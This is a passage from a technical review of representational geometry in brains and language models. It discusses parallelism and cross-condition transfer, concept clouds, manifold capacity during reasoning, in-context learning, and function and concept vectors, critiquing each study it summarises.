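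The task may explain the change. If a monkey must hold the button for A in context 1 and for B in context 2, and release it otherwise, a readout of the action has to separate the two corners on one diagonal of the square from the two on the other. No straight line can do this, but a plane can if one corner moves out of the square's plane, to (4, 4, 3). The weights (−1, −1, 3) then give scores of 0 and 1 for the "hold" conditions and −4 for both "release" conditions. A moderate distortion of this kind leaves transfer intact, but a large one can destroy it. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex mixes image and context to choose an action, though they had too few neurons to test whether this mixing caused the loss of transfer.

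Transfer was also worse on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, falling by 10.7 percentage points in the hippocampus and by 6.9 and 6.5 points in the two prefrontal areas. Ordinary decoding fell by 5.3 to 6.9 points, but these drops were not significant, and the estimates were about three times as uncertain as those for transfer. Behaviour may depend on the geometry and not just on whether the context is present, but the recordings can't rule out that the whole context signal was weaker on error trials.

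### The same task in language models

*Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (2024) extended this research to neurosurgical patients. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, turned the task into text. Each line of the prompt contained one of four made-up words, such as "baf", followed by the correct response ("left" or "right") and a reward of $25 or $5. All four correct responses reversed every 15 to 32 lines. A model could detect the reversal from the first line that contradicted the earlier ones, and then had to reverse its responses to the other three words. Because the words were made up, the model had to learn the task from the examples in its prompt.

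Zeng and Wang ran 30 sessions with each of 11 open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They counted inference as present if the model did better than chance on the first new word after the one that revealed the switch. This was the case in 16.2% of sessions. They then measured how well the activations represented the context, across different words:

| Measure | Inference present | Inference absent |
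|---|---|---|
| Parallelism, before the next word | 0.446 | 0.367 |
| Parallelism, after the word | 0.495 | 0.407 |
| Cross-condition generalisation, before | 81.8% | 76.2% |
| Cross-condition generalisation, after | 85.0% | 75.4% |
| Ordinary decoding, before | 79.4% | 75.5% |
| Ordinary decoding, after | 86.2% | 78.8% |

The scores measured before the word appeared are a poor test of transfer. The next word was drawn at random, and the activations contained almost no information about it, so grouping them by that word was close to splitting them at random. A readout should transfer between random groups about as well as it works within them, and it did. They mainly measure how clearly the model represents the context.

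After the word appears, transfer is a real test, and both transfer and ordinary decoding were better in sessions with inference. In an analysis that grouped trials by context, response and reward, ordinary decoding rose by 13.3 points and transfer by 9.0. The parallelism score also rises when a signal becomes stronger, because noise in the estimated centres then tilts the displacements less. The representation of context was clearly stronger in sessions with inference, but there is weaker evidence that its geometry was more parallel than the stronger signal alone would make it.

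Larger models inferred the switch more often, with a correlation of 0.83 between the share of sessions in which they did so and the logarithm of model size. The trends in geometry were less clear. After the word, ordinary decoding of the context improved significantly with size, but cross-condition generalisation (rank correlation 0.49, p = 0.12) and parallelism (0.40, p = 0.23) did not. Before the word, only parallelism increased significantly with size (0.66, p = 0.03), and this result would not be significant after correcting for the six trends tested.

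To test whether the geometry causes inference, Zeng and Wang trained the models with a loss that only encouraged parallel displacements for context, response and reward, and did not train them to predict text. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. Accuracy on the first new word rose by 20.6 points when the loss was applied to the higher layers, but by a statistically insignificant 4.8 points when it was applied to the lower ones.

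This is better evidence than the correlations, but the loss used the true context of every trial, which the model normally has to infer. The training may have helped by teaching the models to recognise the context, regardless of the angles between directions. A control with the same labels but no reward for parallel directions could separate the two explanations, as the shuffled helix did for addition. Zeng and Wang also trained the models on the task's text without any geometric loss. Inference then appeared in 76.1% of sessions, and parallelism rose from 0.48 to 0.64, so learning the task can itself make the directions more parallel.

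### How training makes directions parallel

Labels alone can also produce parallel directions. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two equal groups, and a linear readout could decode all of them. Only the readouts for the two labeled divisions transferred to new digits significantly better than chance. *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2025) analyzes the optimum of the training objective. According to Yang and colleagues, the last layer's directions are perfectly parallel at that optimum.

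Yang and colleagues worked out the path towards the end of training for a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. Its inputs vary in shape and colour. They assume that the readout is always the best one for the current hidden activations, and that the data treat the two values of each concept symmetrically. If s is 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and c is 1 for red and −1 for blue, one can write the centre of each class as

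$$\mu = a + s\,v_{\text{shape}} + c\,v_{\text{colour}} + s\,c\,v_{\text{mix}}$$

The displacement from circle to square is 2(v_shape + v_mix) for red shapes and 2(v_shape − v_mix) for blue ones. The vectors are perpendicular under the symmetry assumption, so the parallelism is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\|v_{\text{mix}}\|^2}{\|v_{\text{shape}}\|^2}$$

Parallelism thus depends only on how strong the mixed pattern is relative to the shape pattern. Let λ be the strength of either pattern in the hidden layer, and λ_x and λ_y its strengths in the inputs and in the target outputs. During training,

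$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \frac{2\gamma\,\lambda_x\lambda_y\,\lambda}{(1+\gamma\lambda)^2}$$

where γ is larger the less the training penalises large readout weights. The product of the strengths in inputs and targets therefore sets the speed. While λ is small, it grows exponentially, and the pattern with the larger product pulls far ahead. Once λ is large, λ² grows in proportion to λ_xλ_y, which lets the other pattern partly catch up. The ratio ν then approaches √(ν_xν_y), where ν_x and ν_y are the same ratios for the inputs and targets, and the final parallelism is

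$$\cos\theta_{\infty} = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

Suppose the shape and mixed patterns are equally strong in the inputs, so ν_x = 1. If the network has one output for shape and another for colour, the targets contain no mixed pattern, and the final parallelism is 1. If it instead has a separate output for each of the four combinations, such as "red square", then ν_y is also 1 and the final parallelism is 0. Both networks can learn to label every item correctly, but only the first learns a shape direction that transfers between colours. In a language model, the targets are the next tokens, so ν_y depends on the same word statistics that influence word vectors.

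Parallelism can also peak during training and then decline, because the network learns the shape pattern before the mixed one. The smaller the initial weights, the closer the peak comes to 1 and the longer it lasts. A network may therefore look perfectly parallel when training stops, even though longer training would lower the score. More layers raise the final parallelism if the targets are more parallel than the inputs. With ν_x = 1 and ν_y = 0.04, it is 0.67 with one hidden layer and 0.86 with four.

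Nonlinear networks can fail to produce parallel directions even when linear ones do. In very wide networks that replace negative numbers with zero, separate outputs for shape and colour guarantee perfect parallelism only if the mixed pattern in the inputs is no stronger than the shape pattern. If it is much stronger, the score approaches −1, and a readout learned on red shapes gives blue shapes the opposite labels. Yang and colleagues also prove, for this and one other type of nonlinearity, that if the score is positive before the nonlinear step, the activations after it are never more parallel than those before.

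Small image networks behaved broadly as the linear theory predicts. Their final parallelism increased with the number of layers, and starting from smaller weights raised their peak parallelism. In Gemma 4 E2B, the researchers removed the nonlinearity from the last perceptron and tested 18 translation concepts, such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs each. Parallelism increased for all 18. Transfer improved or stayed the same for 17 of them, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point.

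## Concept clouds inside language models

The few-shot formula isn't specific to images, so it also applies to language models if the learner fits a readout to stored activations instead of putting the examples in a prompt.

In *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models*, Schrage, Irie and Sompolinsky (2024) applied the theory to categories of concepts in this way, using activations from various layers of LLaMA-3-8B. They confirmed that the theory also applies to text-embedding-3-large, an OpenAI model that turns text into a vector. They report that some properties of the clouds, and how these vary across layers, are unique to language models.

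Readouts on stored activations also work in practice. Buckmann and Hill, in *Improving text classification*, used 17 tasks that sort sentences into two to four classes. Logistic regression on a small language model's activations, trained on only dozens of labelled examples per class, often matched or beat a much larger model. The classes are therefore fairly easy to separate, but we can infer little about learning from one or five examples, because the study used dozens and a fitted readout.

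### One word, many contexts

Researchers studying language models have to choose what counts as one example of a concept, and the choice affects the size and shape of the cloud. A photograph of a coati is an obvious example of a coati, but the word "coati" can appear in thousands of sentences, and a sentence can be about coatis without containing the word.

*Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tried two definitions of a concept in the same model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A "lexical" concept consists of the occurrences of one word or a few related words in different texts. A "labelled" concept consists of words that human annotators assigned to the same category of meaning. The table compares these with two other definitions.

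| Work | One cloud | One point in the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | a word, such as "carpet" | the word in one Wikipedia passage |
| Tang and colleagues, lexical | a word or a few related words | one occurrence in a text |
| Tang and colleagues, labelled | a category of meaning | one word that belongs to it, in context |
| Chun and colleagues | all problems in which a given step has the answer "true" | one problem, at a fixed place in the written solution |

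The word's position in the sentence matters too. These models process text from left to right, so the activation at "bank" in "the bank of the river" contains no information about the river. A word at the start of a sentence may have almost no context, so Hu and colleagues left such cases out.

Clouds for single words also develop differently from clouds for images. In models such as Llama, which handle word order inside attention, every occurrence of a one-token word starts from the same row of the input table, so its cloud is a single point before the first layer and two different words are trivial to tell apart. Attention then spreads each cloud as it adds context. Photographs of coatis and numbats, by contrast, start out thoroughly mixed in pixel space, and the network has to separate them.

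Tang and colleagues measured how clearly the clouds are separated by enclosing each one in a simple region, which they call a capsule:

$$1-\cos(x,a)\le s, \qquad n_{\text{low}}\le\|x\|\le n_{\text{high}}$$

The axis a is the average direction of the concept's activations. The span s is the largest value of 1 − cos(x, a) among them, and the other two bounds are their smallest and largest lengths. The region is a cone with its tip and far end cut off. Capsules fitted to 50 examples of a concept contained 94.3% of new examples on average.

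To measure how often a capsule accepts examples without the concept, the researchers tested it on equal numbers of examples with and without it. Their disentanglement score is the share of accepted examples that have the concept, so 0.5 means that the capsule accepts both kinds at the same rate. Lexical concepts scored 0.79 on average and labelled concepts 0.57. At the average coverage for each type of concept, this means that the capsules accept about 26% and 72% of examples without the concept, respectively. Changing the definition of an example therefore made a large difference to the score within one model.

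For lexical concepts, the score generally fell towards the later layers, as expected if the clouds start as points and spread. In several image encoders, the score rose instead, markedly so near the last layers.

Visual concepts scored only 0.50 to 0.55 on average, but a readout might still work on them. Suppose two clouds on a line follow normal distributions whose centres are three standard deviations apart. Assigning each point to the nearer centre gives an error of 7%. An interval that extends 2.3 standard deviations to either side of one centre covers 98% of its own cloud and 24% of the other, for a score of 0.80. A readout only needs a boundary between the clouds, so it can work even when a capsule that encloses one cloud also takes in part of the other. The pictures also came from cluttered scenes in which the object typically filled 30% of the image, so pictures of different concepts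 may have had much in common.

### Context as a displacement

For a learner, the spread that context causes matters less than whether context moves different words alike. Hu and colleagues measured this with six short prompts. The neutral one was "Thinking of the following concept:" followed by the word. The other five directed attention to the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. If r(w, c) is the activation at word w in prompt c, the displacement is

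$$\phi(w) = r(w, c) - r(w, \text{neutral})$$

For two words a and b, it follows that

$$r(a,c)-r(b,c) = \big[r(a,\text{neutral})-r(b,\text{neutral})\big] + \big[\phi(a)-\phi(b)\big]$$

If a prompt moved every word by the same vector, the last bracket would be zero, and a readout learned in the neutral prompt would need only a new threshold to work in that prompt. This is the parallelism described in the previous section, with prompts in place of stimuli.

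The researchers measured displacements for about 1,000 words at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model. The displacements typically lay 38 to 50 degrees from their average direction, compared with about 90 degrees for random vectors, so the average direction accounts for roughly 40% to 60% of their squared length. A single vector is therefore a fair first approximation to what a prompt does, though it misses about half of the effect. The researchers conclude that no single direction dominates, because the first principal component accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variance. But principal components describe deviations from the average, so this figure leaves out the direction the words share.

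Some of the remainder follows the meaning of the words. The researchers looked at concreteness, as rated by people, and density, which is how similar a word's word2vec vector is to those of other words. They chose the vocabulary so that the two were uncorrelated. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the rank correlations were:

| Property of the word | Length of the displacement | Angle from the average direction |
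|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | −0.13 to 0.22 | −0.41 to −0.21 |
| Density | −0.32 to −0.22 | −0.23 to −0.10 |

In response to prompts, words with many close neighbours moved less far, and abstract words moved in more unusual directions. The correlations are consistent across models but modest. Even the strongest, −0.41, accounts for only about 17% of the variation in rank.

To test whether different models share this pattern, Hu and colleagues used one model to predict displacements in another. To predict how a prompt moves "violin" in Gemma 2 9B, for example, their method finds words that move in a similar direction to "violin" in Qwen2.5-7B, then averages those words' displacements in Gemma, giving more weight to the more similar ones. For words held out of the average, the predictions had some success with both the length and direction of the displacement, even after the researchers subtracted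 the average displacement. With shuffled weights or random vectors, success was close to zero. The results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B.

This transfer is weaker than it may sound, because Qwen supplies only the weights and every vector in the prediction comes from the target model. Neither baseline tests whether the displacements in Qwen were needed. If similar words move in similar ways, weights based on word2vec similarity alone might have worked too.

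The researchers did use word2vec as a control for a related question, whether models arrange the words themselves alike within a given prompt. Language models resembled one another more than they resembled word2vec or GloVe, and shuffling which prompt each word appeared in weakened the resemblance. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also had displacements more like those of Qwen2.5-32B (correlation 0.78). The correlation with model size was weaker (0.31) and not significant. However, five of the models in this comparison belong to the same family as Qwen2.5-32B, and the researchers acknowledge that better models may simply have had better training data.

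### Separability while a model reasons

When a language model solves a problem in steps, its activations change with every token it writes. Chun and colleagues tracked whether the possible answers to each step were easy to separate in these activations at each moment. Their main task was to evaluate logical expressions with 31 operations, nested as in ((True and False) or (True xor True)). Ministral 3 8B Reasoning correctly evaluated 99.2% of 256 expressions when it worked through them one operation at a time, and 59% when it had to answer at once.

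For each operation, the researchers divided the 256 problems into those where its result was true and those where it was false. They compared the activations at fixed places in the solution, such as just before the model wrote the result. Their measure was manifold capacity, the number of clouds per dimension that a flat boundary can separate. Here there are only two clouds and the labels are the actual results rather than coin tosses, so

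$$\alpha = \frac{2}{N^*}$$

where N* is the number of random dimensions needed to separate true from false. If the activations contained no information about the result, 256 points would need about 128 dimensions, and the capacity would be about 0.016. If 10 dimensions were enough, it would be 0.2.

The capacity for an operation rose as the model worked on it, peaked just before the model wrote the result, and then quickly fell close to baseline. When the model later needed that result for the next operation up the tree, the capacity rose again, though less than the first time. The first rise began in layers 13 to 15 and spread to the other layers by the time the model was about to write the result. Afterwards, the early layers kept the result separable for a while, but the middle and later ones did not.

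The capacity for the earlier results still rose a second time when the researchers had the model write asterisks in place of the whole logical expression. This suggests that the second rise did not occur only because the model was about to repeat those results in its text. The same rise and fall appeared when Ministral read a paragraph about an applicant and checked age, income and other facts against a set of rules. Qwen2.5-14B and gpt-oss-20b also showed it on the logic task, although gpt-oss-20b got only 78% of the final answers right.

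Linear probes could still read a result with more than 90% accuracy while the model worked on the next two operations, even though the capacity had already collapsed. Chun and colleagues interpret high probe accuracy as "retention", meaning that the information is still there, and high capacity as "readiness", meaning that the model has arranged it for use. On this view, the model makes a result easy to separate only when it needs that result, which leaves room for others. The effective dimension of the activations stayed around 10 throughout.

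The gap may have a simpler explanation. If true and false differ only along one axis, a probe can learn to read that axis and ignore the rest, however much the activations vary along them. A random projection mixes all the axes, so the capacity falls whenever other variation grows relative to the difference between true and false. The later layers of a network use trained weights rather than random projections, so they could pick out one axis as a probe does. The fall in capacity therefore shows that the result makes up a smaller part of the activation, but not that the model can no longer use it.

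Each operation in the tree combines a left and a right input. The direction that separated true from false for the left input was much the same across the whole tree, as was the direction for the right input, which suggests that the model applies one procedure everywhere. The researchers also found that the direction for a result when the model first computes it is mostly perpendicular to the direction when the model uses it again. They take this as a sign that the model rotates old results out of the way. This finding is harder to interpret, because one would also expect two poorly estimated directions to be nearly perpendicular.

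### Following a concept through training

Tang and colleagues also used their capsules to study how three kinds of training change a concept's cloud. For each kind, they fitted a capsule to the same concept at several points in training and compared the axes, spans and lengths.

| Training | Where the clouds changed | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained from scratch on images with captions | in every layer examined, for most concepts | axes turned; cones widened in earlier layers and narrowed in the last |
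| Qwen2-VL, rewarded for answering questions about images | almost only in the last layer | axes turned slightly; spans hardly changed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewarded for solving maths problems | in a few layers, for a few concepts | some cones narrowed |

In CLIP's last layer, the average span fell from 0.61 to 0.28, which means the angle between the axis and the most distant example shrank from about 67 to 44 degrees. Narrower cones would make new concepts easier to learn if the centres stayed equally far apart. But the researchers measured each concept separately, so their results don't show whether the centres also moved closer together.

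The change in Qwen2-VL was much smaller. The axes in the last layer moved by a cosine distance of about 0.026, or 13 degrees. Fitting the same visual concept twice in an unchanged model, with different sets of 50 images, gave an average distance of 0.014. The change in the last layer is probably real, though, because sampling noise would affect every layer, and the axes in the earlier layers barely moved.

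In the maths model, the researchers followed 18 concepts, including arithmetic operations and units of measurement, in five layers. The span changed little in most of the 90 combinations of concept and layer. The clearest exception was the word "minute" in layer 27, whose span fell from 0.711 to 0.594. Accuracy on new problems rose from 51.2% to 53.6% over the same training. But the span depends on the single most distant example, so one unusual sentence moving closer to the rest could produce such a drop. The most striking change among 90 combinations may also be partly due to chance.

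The three cases also differ in model, data and length of training, so the comparison can't show that rewards change clouds less than training from scratch does. The researchers trained Qwen2-VL with LoRA, a method that restricts how the weights can change, and that restriction alone may have kept the effect small. Tang and colleagues present all three patterns as hypotheses to test with other models, data and random starting points.

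## Learning a concept from examples in the prompt

Training changes a cloud by changing the weights that produce it, whereas examples in a prompt change only the activations. If every sentence in a prompt is labeled 0 or 1, the model chooses between the labels with the same two unembedding vectors, whatever the labels mean. It therefore has to move the activation to the correct side of a boundary that training has already fixed, while a learner that fits a readout can place the boundary to suit the clouds. Prompts can change activations in useful ways. After a list of numbers, Llama's activation encoded their mean and spread, and a model's activations represented the context more clearly in sessions where it inferred that a rule had reversed.

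### Labels made from the model's own activations

A model that labels film reviews correctly after a few examples may only have recognised a task from its training. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, made this less likely by deriving the labels from the model itself. They ran each sentence through the model, averaged its activations at one layer, and took the dot product of that average with a chosen axis. Sentences with a positive dot product were labelled 1 and the rest 0. One axis came from a logistic regression on the dataset's own labels, such as moral or immoral. The others were principal components, ranging from the first, along which the sentences vary most, to the 512th, along which they hardly vary. Most of these components have no obvious meaning, but a linear readout at the layer that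 defined the labels can reproduce them perfectly in every task.

The prompt described the model as a human subject in a neurofeedback experiment, then listed 500 labelled sentences. At each label, the researchers recorded whether the model favoured "0" or "1", given the preceding text. They sampled 100 such lists for each task and ran each list again with 0 and 1 swapped, so that a fixed tendency to label moral sentences 1 would not raise average accuracy. They tested eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters on sentences about everyday morality, and also tested one of them, Qwen3 4B, on four other datasets.

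Accuracy rose with the number of examples, quickly for the logistic-regression axis and components 1, 2, 4 and 8, and much less for components 32, 128 and 512. For the easy axes, the clouds of final-layer activations for the two labels decreased in radius and dimension as the model read more examples, while manifold capacity and the few-shot signal-to-noise ratio increased. These measures changed little for the hard axes. The table gives the correlation of each measure with accuracy.

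| Measure in the final layer | Eight models, one dataset | Qwen3 4B, five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Radius | −0.78 | −0.55 |
| Dimension | −0.87 | −0.58 |

These four results are not independent, because capacity depends on radius and dimension. The link between geometry and accuracy is also much weaker across datasets, where the signal-to-noise ratio accounts for only 12% of the variance in accuracy. Each data point is one combination of model, axis, layer and number of examples, so part of the correlation must come from the contrast between easy and hard axes. Xiong and colleagues did not test whether altering the geometry changes accuracy.

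The table reports the dimension from capacity theory, which depends on the points that constrain the boundary. This is not the dimension in the few-shot formula, so the fall in the table does not contradict the formula's prediction that a lower dimension means more errors. Even for the easiest axes, the signal-to-noise ratio, averaged over models and layers, stayed below 0.4. At 0.4, the formula predicts that a prototype learner with one example of each class would have an error rate of 34%.

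### Why the leading components are easier

A learner that never reshaped its activations would find the same axes easy and hard. Suppose the activations are normally distributed with a total variance of 1, and a share s of this lies along the axis that defines the labels. The centres of the two classes are then √(8s/π) apart. With m examples of each class, a prototype learner's readout includes random errors in all the other directions. If these have an effective dimension D, the correlation ρ between the learner's scores and the true ones is approximately given by

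$$\rho^2 = \frac{\tfrac{8}{\pi}s^2}{\tfrac{8}{\pi}s^2+\tfrac{2(1-s)^2}{Dm}}, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{\arccos\rho}{180^\circ}$$

With D = 50, the errors are:

| Share of variance along the axis | 5 examples of each | 50 of each | 250 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 44% | 34% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 49% | 48% | 46% |

We would therefore expect poor accuracy on component 512 from simple averaging over fixed activations, so the result is little evidence of anything specific to language models. The better evidence for reshaping is that the clouds became easier to separate as the prompt went on, even though the sentences came from the same pool throughout.

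### Six candidate learning rules

Xiong and colleagues then asked which simple learner best predicts the model's answers, including its mistakes. They gave six learners the final-layer activations and labels of all earlier sentences. The six were a prototype learner, an exemplar learner, one that copied the label of the nearest sentence, one that used a Bayesian version of class averages, and two that adjusted a linear readout after each example. The prototype learner agreed with the models most often, both across models and across datasets. Agreement stayed below 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

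Some of the linear learners labelled the sentences more accurately than the language model did, using the same activations. The model therefore does not use all the useful information in its activations. Xiong and colleagues do not report how much more accurate these learners were.

The fit is weaker support for prototype learning than it looks, because the final layer comes after most of the computation. A model could instead find the most similar earlier sentence and copy its label. If copying moved the activations for the two labels in opposite directions, the class averages would differ along that line. A prototype learner fitted to those activations would then reproduce the model's answers, even though the model never averaged anything. A fairer test would fit the six learners to activations computed without the examples.

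The exemplar rule was also at a disadvantage because it adds up similarity scores over all stored examples of a class, which favours the class with more of them. With six examples against four, this adds log 1.5, or 0.41, to the larger class's score. On the same scale, a sentence is on average only about 0.25 closer to its own class's centre than to the other class's, even for an axis with a tenth of the variance. The researchers also tried only one setting for how much more a close example counts than a distant one.

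### Separable activations, wrong answers

Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, distinguished two reasons why a model might misclassify a sentence. Its activations may not separate the categories, or they may separate them along directions that aren't aligned with the unembedding vectors. Manifold capacity measures only how well the activations separate the categories. The study used Llama-3.1-8B and sentences written by another language model, each with one of five emotions, one of five topics and one of five intents. A prompt contained either an instruction that named the categories, between 1 and 40 solved examples, or a "soft prompt", a few artificial input vectors optimised for the task.

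The instruction was more accurate than up to five examples, and larger sets of examples were more accurate than the instruction. Soft prompts beat both. The three methods changed the activations in different places:

| Prompt | Average over the sentence's tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | little change | capacity rises from about layer 8 |
| Examples | capacity rises in early and middle layers | capacity rises most |
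| Soft prompt | changes only in later layers | capacity rises late, to a level between the other two |

The examples had almost the same effect on the sentence's own tokens when the researchers replaced the category names with letters or consistently swapped them, for instance by labelling joyful sentences "Anger". The example sentences therefore mattered more here than their labels. Even examples of sorting by topic made emotions easier to separate in the middle layers, but they made emotions harder to separate at the last token in the final layers.

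Capacity was a poor guide to accuracy in this study. After two or three examples, the last token's activations were easier to separate than after the instruction, but the model's answers were worse. With five examples, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60%, depending on which examples the prompt contained, but capacity at each layer was nearly the same for the best and worst prompts. When the names were swapped, the model failed to learn the new labels, although capacity was as high as with the correct names.

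Differences in how the two studies count errors may partly explain the apparent conflict with the high correlations that Xiong and colleagues found. Xiong's group compared only the scores for "0" and "1", while Kirsanov and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the right label scored higher than every other token in the vocabulary. Random guessing among five emotions would be right 20% of the time, so a model that scored below 10% was probably often writing something that wasn't one of the labels. Separability matters more when the scoring rules out that kind of failure. The correlations of Xiong's group also come from tasks of very different difficulty, while the prompts with five examples all posed the same task.

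Two other papers disagree on whether models use what a prompt teaches them. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that open models often fail to apply new meanings defined in a prompt, even when their activations encode those meanings. *Context Is King* (2026) found that an explicit rule can determine whether the activations for a set of items form a cycle or a branching tree, and that this arrangement causally affects the model's output. Stating a structure may work better than leaving the model to infer it.

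Prompts can also change the shape of a cloud of activations, as well as its position. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) compared activations for the same content under different instructions in six models. Shifting and rotating the activations from one prompt made a model behave more as it did under another. But only a general linear map, which can also stretch and mix dimensions, came close to reproducing the arrangement of activations under the other prompt. How much each step contributed varied with the model and the task.

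### Subjects in early layers, answers in late ones

An earlier study showed that a model's representations can differ in geometry even when its accuracy is similar. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) tested models on 9,181 multiple-choice questions from the 57 subjects of MMLU. They either put five solved questions in the prompt or fine-tuned the model (trained its weights further) until it was about as accurate without examples as it had been with them. They then looked for clusters among the activations at the last token.

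With five examples, the clusters in early layers matched the subjects. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, Llama 3 8B reached 0.82, Llama 3 70B 0.72 and Mistral 7B 0.63. Without examples, all three stayed below 0.27. In layer 4 of the 8B model, 75 of 77 clusters had more than 80% of their points from a single subject. Fine-tuning instead sharpened clusters in the second half of the network, where they matched the answer letters A to D.

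Part of the subject clustering may simply reflect shared text, because the examples came from a set with only five questions per subject, so all prompts on one subject were mostly the same. Testing prompts with examples from other subjects could show how much clustering remains without this overlap. The general difference between early and later layers still fits *From Compression to Expression*, which reports that early layers condense the examples into compact information about the task and later layers apply it to the new item.

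### When the path straightens

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured how activations move from one token to the next. If x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on are the activations of successive tokens at one layer, each step is a vector v_k = x_{k+1} − x_k, and the curvature is the angle between neighbouring steps:

$$c_k = \arccos\frac{v_k\cdot v_{k+1}}{\|v_k\|\,\|v_{k+1}\|}$$

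The angle between successive steps is 0 degrees on a straight path. It is about 120 degrees on a path through unrelated points in many dimensions, because each step tends to undo half of the previous one. The researchers averaged the angles over a passage and defined straightening as the decrease in this average from the first layer to a later one. A straight path might help prediction, since one could extrapolate the next point from the last two.

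Gemma-2-27B's internal representations of 600 passages of ordinary prose followed the straightest paths in layers 15 to 25, and the effect diminished when the researchers shuffled the words. They then assigned 36 common words to the squares of a 6 × 6 grid and gave the model the words from a random walk across the grid. As the text grew to 1,024 tokens, the model increasingly predicted words from neighbouring squares. In 200 test walks of five words each, the representations also followed a straighter path late in the text than early on, by 0.75 standard deviations (p < 0.001). The path was no straighter for a walk that had already occurred once than for a new one (p = 0.95), so simple copying doesn't explain the result.

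In a harder version, each square of a hidden 4 × 4 grid could produce any of four related words. Straightening increased by 1.16 standard deviations, and by 0.6 for pairs of words that had never been neighbours in the text but belonged to neighbouring squares. In the first grid, average straightening correlated at 0.99 with the scores for neighbouring words. But this correlation is based on only five text lengths, and any two quantities that grow steadily with length would be highly correlated.

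Question-and-answer prompts gave a different picture. The researchers used 100 prompts per task, each with eight solved examples such as "Latvia" and "Riga", and divided every example into three parts:

| Part of the country-capital prompt | Change in straightening with more examples |
|---|---|
| Question | drops by 2.18 standard deviations after the first example, then no further effect |
| Line break and "A:" | increases steadily (p < 0.001) |
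| Answer | no significant change (p = 0.72) |

Other tasks showed similar patterns. For riddles with five options, eight examples in the prompt made the model's path through the list of options straighter by 1.8 standard deviations and its path through the answer less straight by 1.0. The model thus straightens its path through the predictable template, but not through the step where it has to apply the rule.

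Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models have several mechanisms for using context. Their data support the narrower claim that straightening is not a general sign of learning. In the few-shot tasks, they focused on prompts that the model answered correctly, so they didn't compare the paths of right and wrong answers. Answers like "Riga" are also only one or a few tokens long, which leaves little path to straighten. The researchers acknowledge that all of these results are correlational.

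### Function vectors and concept vectors

Two groups, led by Roee Hendel and Eric Todd, found in 2023 that a single vector can summarise the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. To find one for antonyms, researchers give the model prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" and average each attention head's output at the last token. They then replace the example inputs with unrelated words ("house → cold, eagle → small") and substitute one head's average output from the intact prompts. If this makes "dirty" more probable, that head carries information about the task. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads that have the largest effect. Adding it to the activations for a prompt that contains only "fast:" can make the model answer "slow".

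Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, found that this vector depends on the question's format as well as on the concept of an antonym. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from multiple-choice prompts resembled one another even when the concepts differed. The researchers therefore looked instead for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts showed the same concept, whatever the format, and called the sum of these outputs a concept vector. Vectors for a single concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions.

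Concept vectors steer the model's output more weakly than function vectors do. With no examples in the prompt, steering with function vectors produced the right answer about 50% of the time in the 8B model, compared with 14% for concept vectors. In the 70B model, the figures were 58% and 2%. A concept vector can represent the right concept even when the model's answer is wrong.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) extended the same group's work to seven concepts and four models. The 20 best heads for each kind of vector had at most four in common. To test steering, the researchers used prompts that mixed antonyms with translation into French. Given "salty", Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The table shows which token's probability rose most when they added an antonym vector, and by how many percentage points.

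| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su", the start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

Function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular across formats, but they can still share a component. Suppose open questions contribute (10, 0, 0) to a vector, multiple choice contributes (0, 10, 0), antonyms contribute (0, 0, 2), and categories contribute (0, 0, −2). The two antonym vectors then have a cosine of 0.04, while antonyms and categories in the same format have a cosine of 0.92. The antonym component is identical in both formats, and subtracting each format's average would reveal it. The steering results are better evidence than these cosines because they show that the format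 component changes what the model writes.

Concept vectors also have an advantage in any comparison of similarity, because the researchers chose the heads for that property. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) cautions that a high similarity score proves neither independence from format nor causal use. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, concept vectors worked only when the prompt already contained examples of the concept. They may amplify a task that function vectors have to set up, or they may belong to a backup mechanism. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracted function vectors from instructions as well as from examples and found that the two kinds rely on partly different heads.

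### Averaging or retrieval

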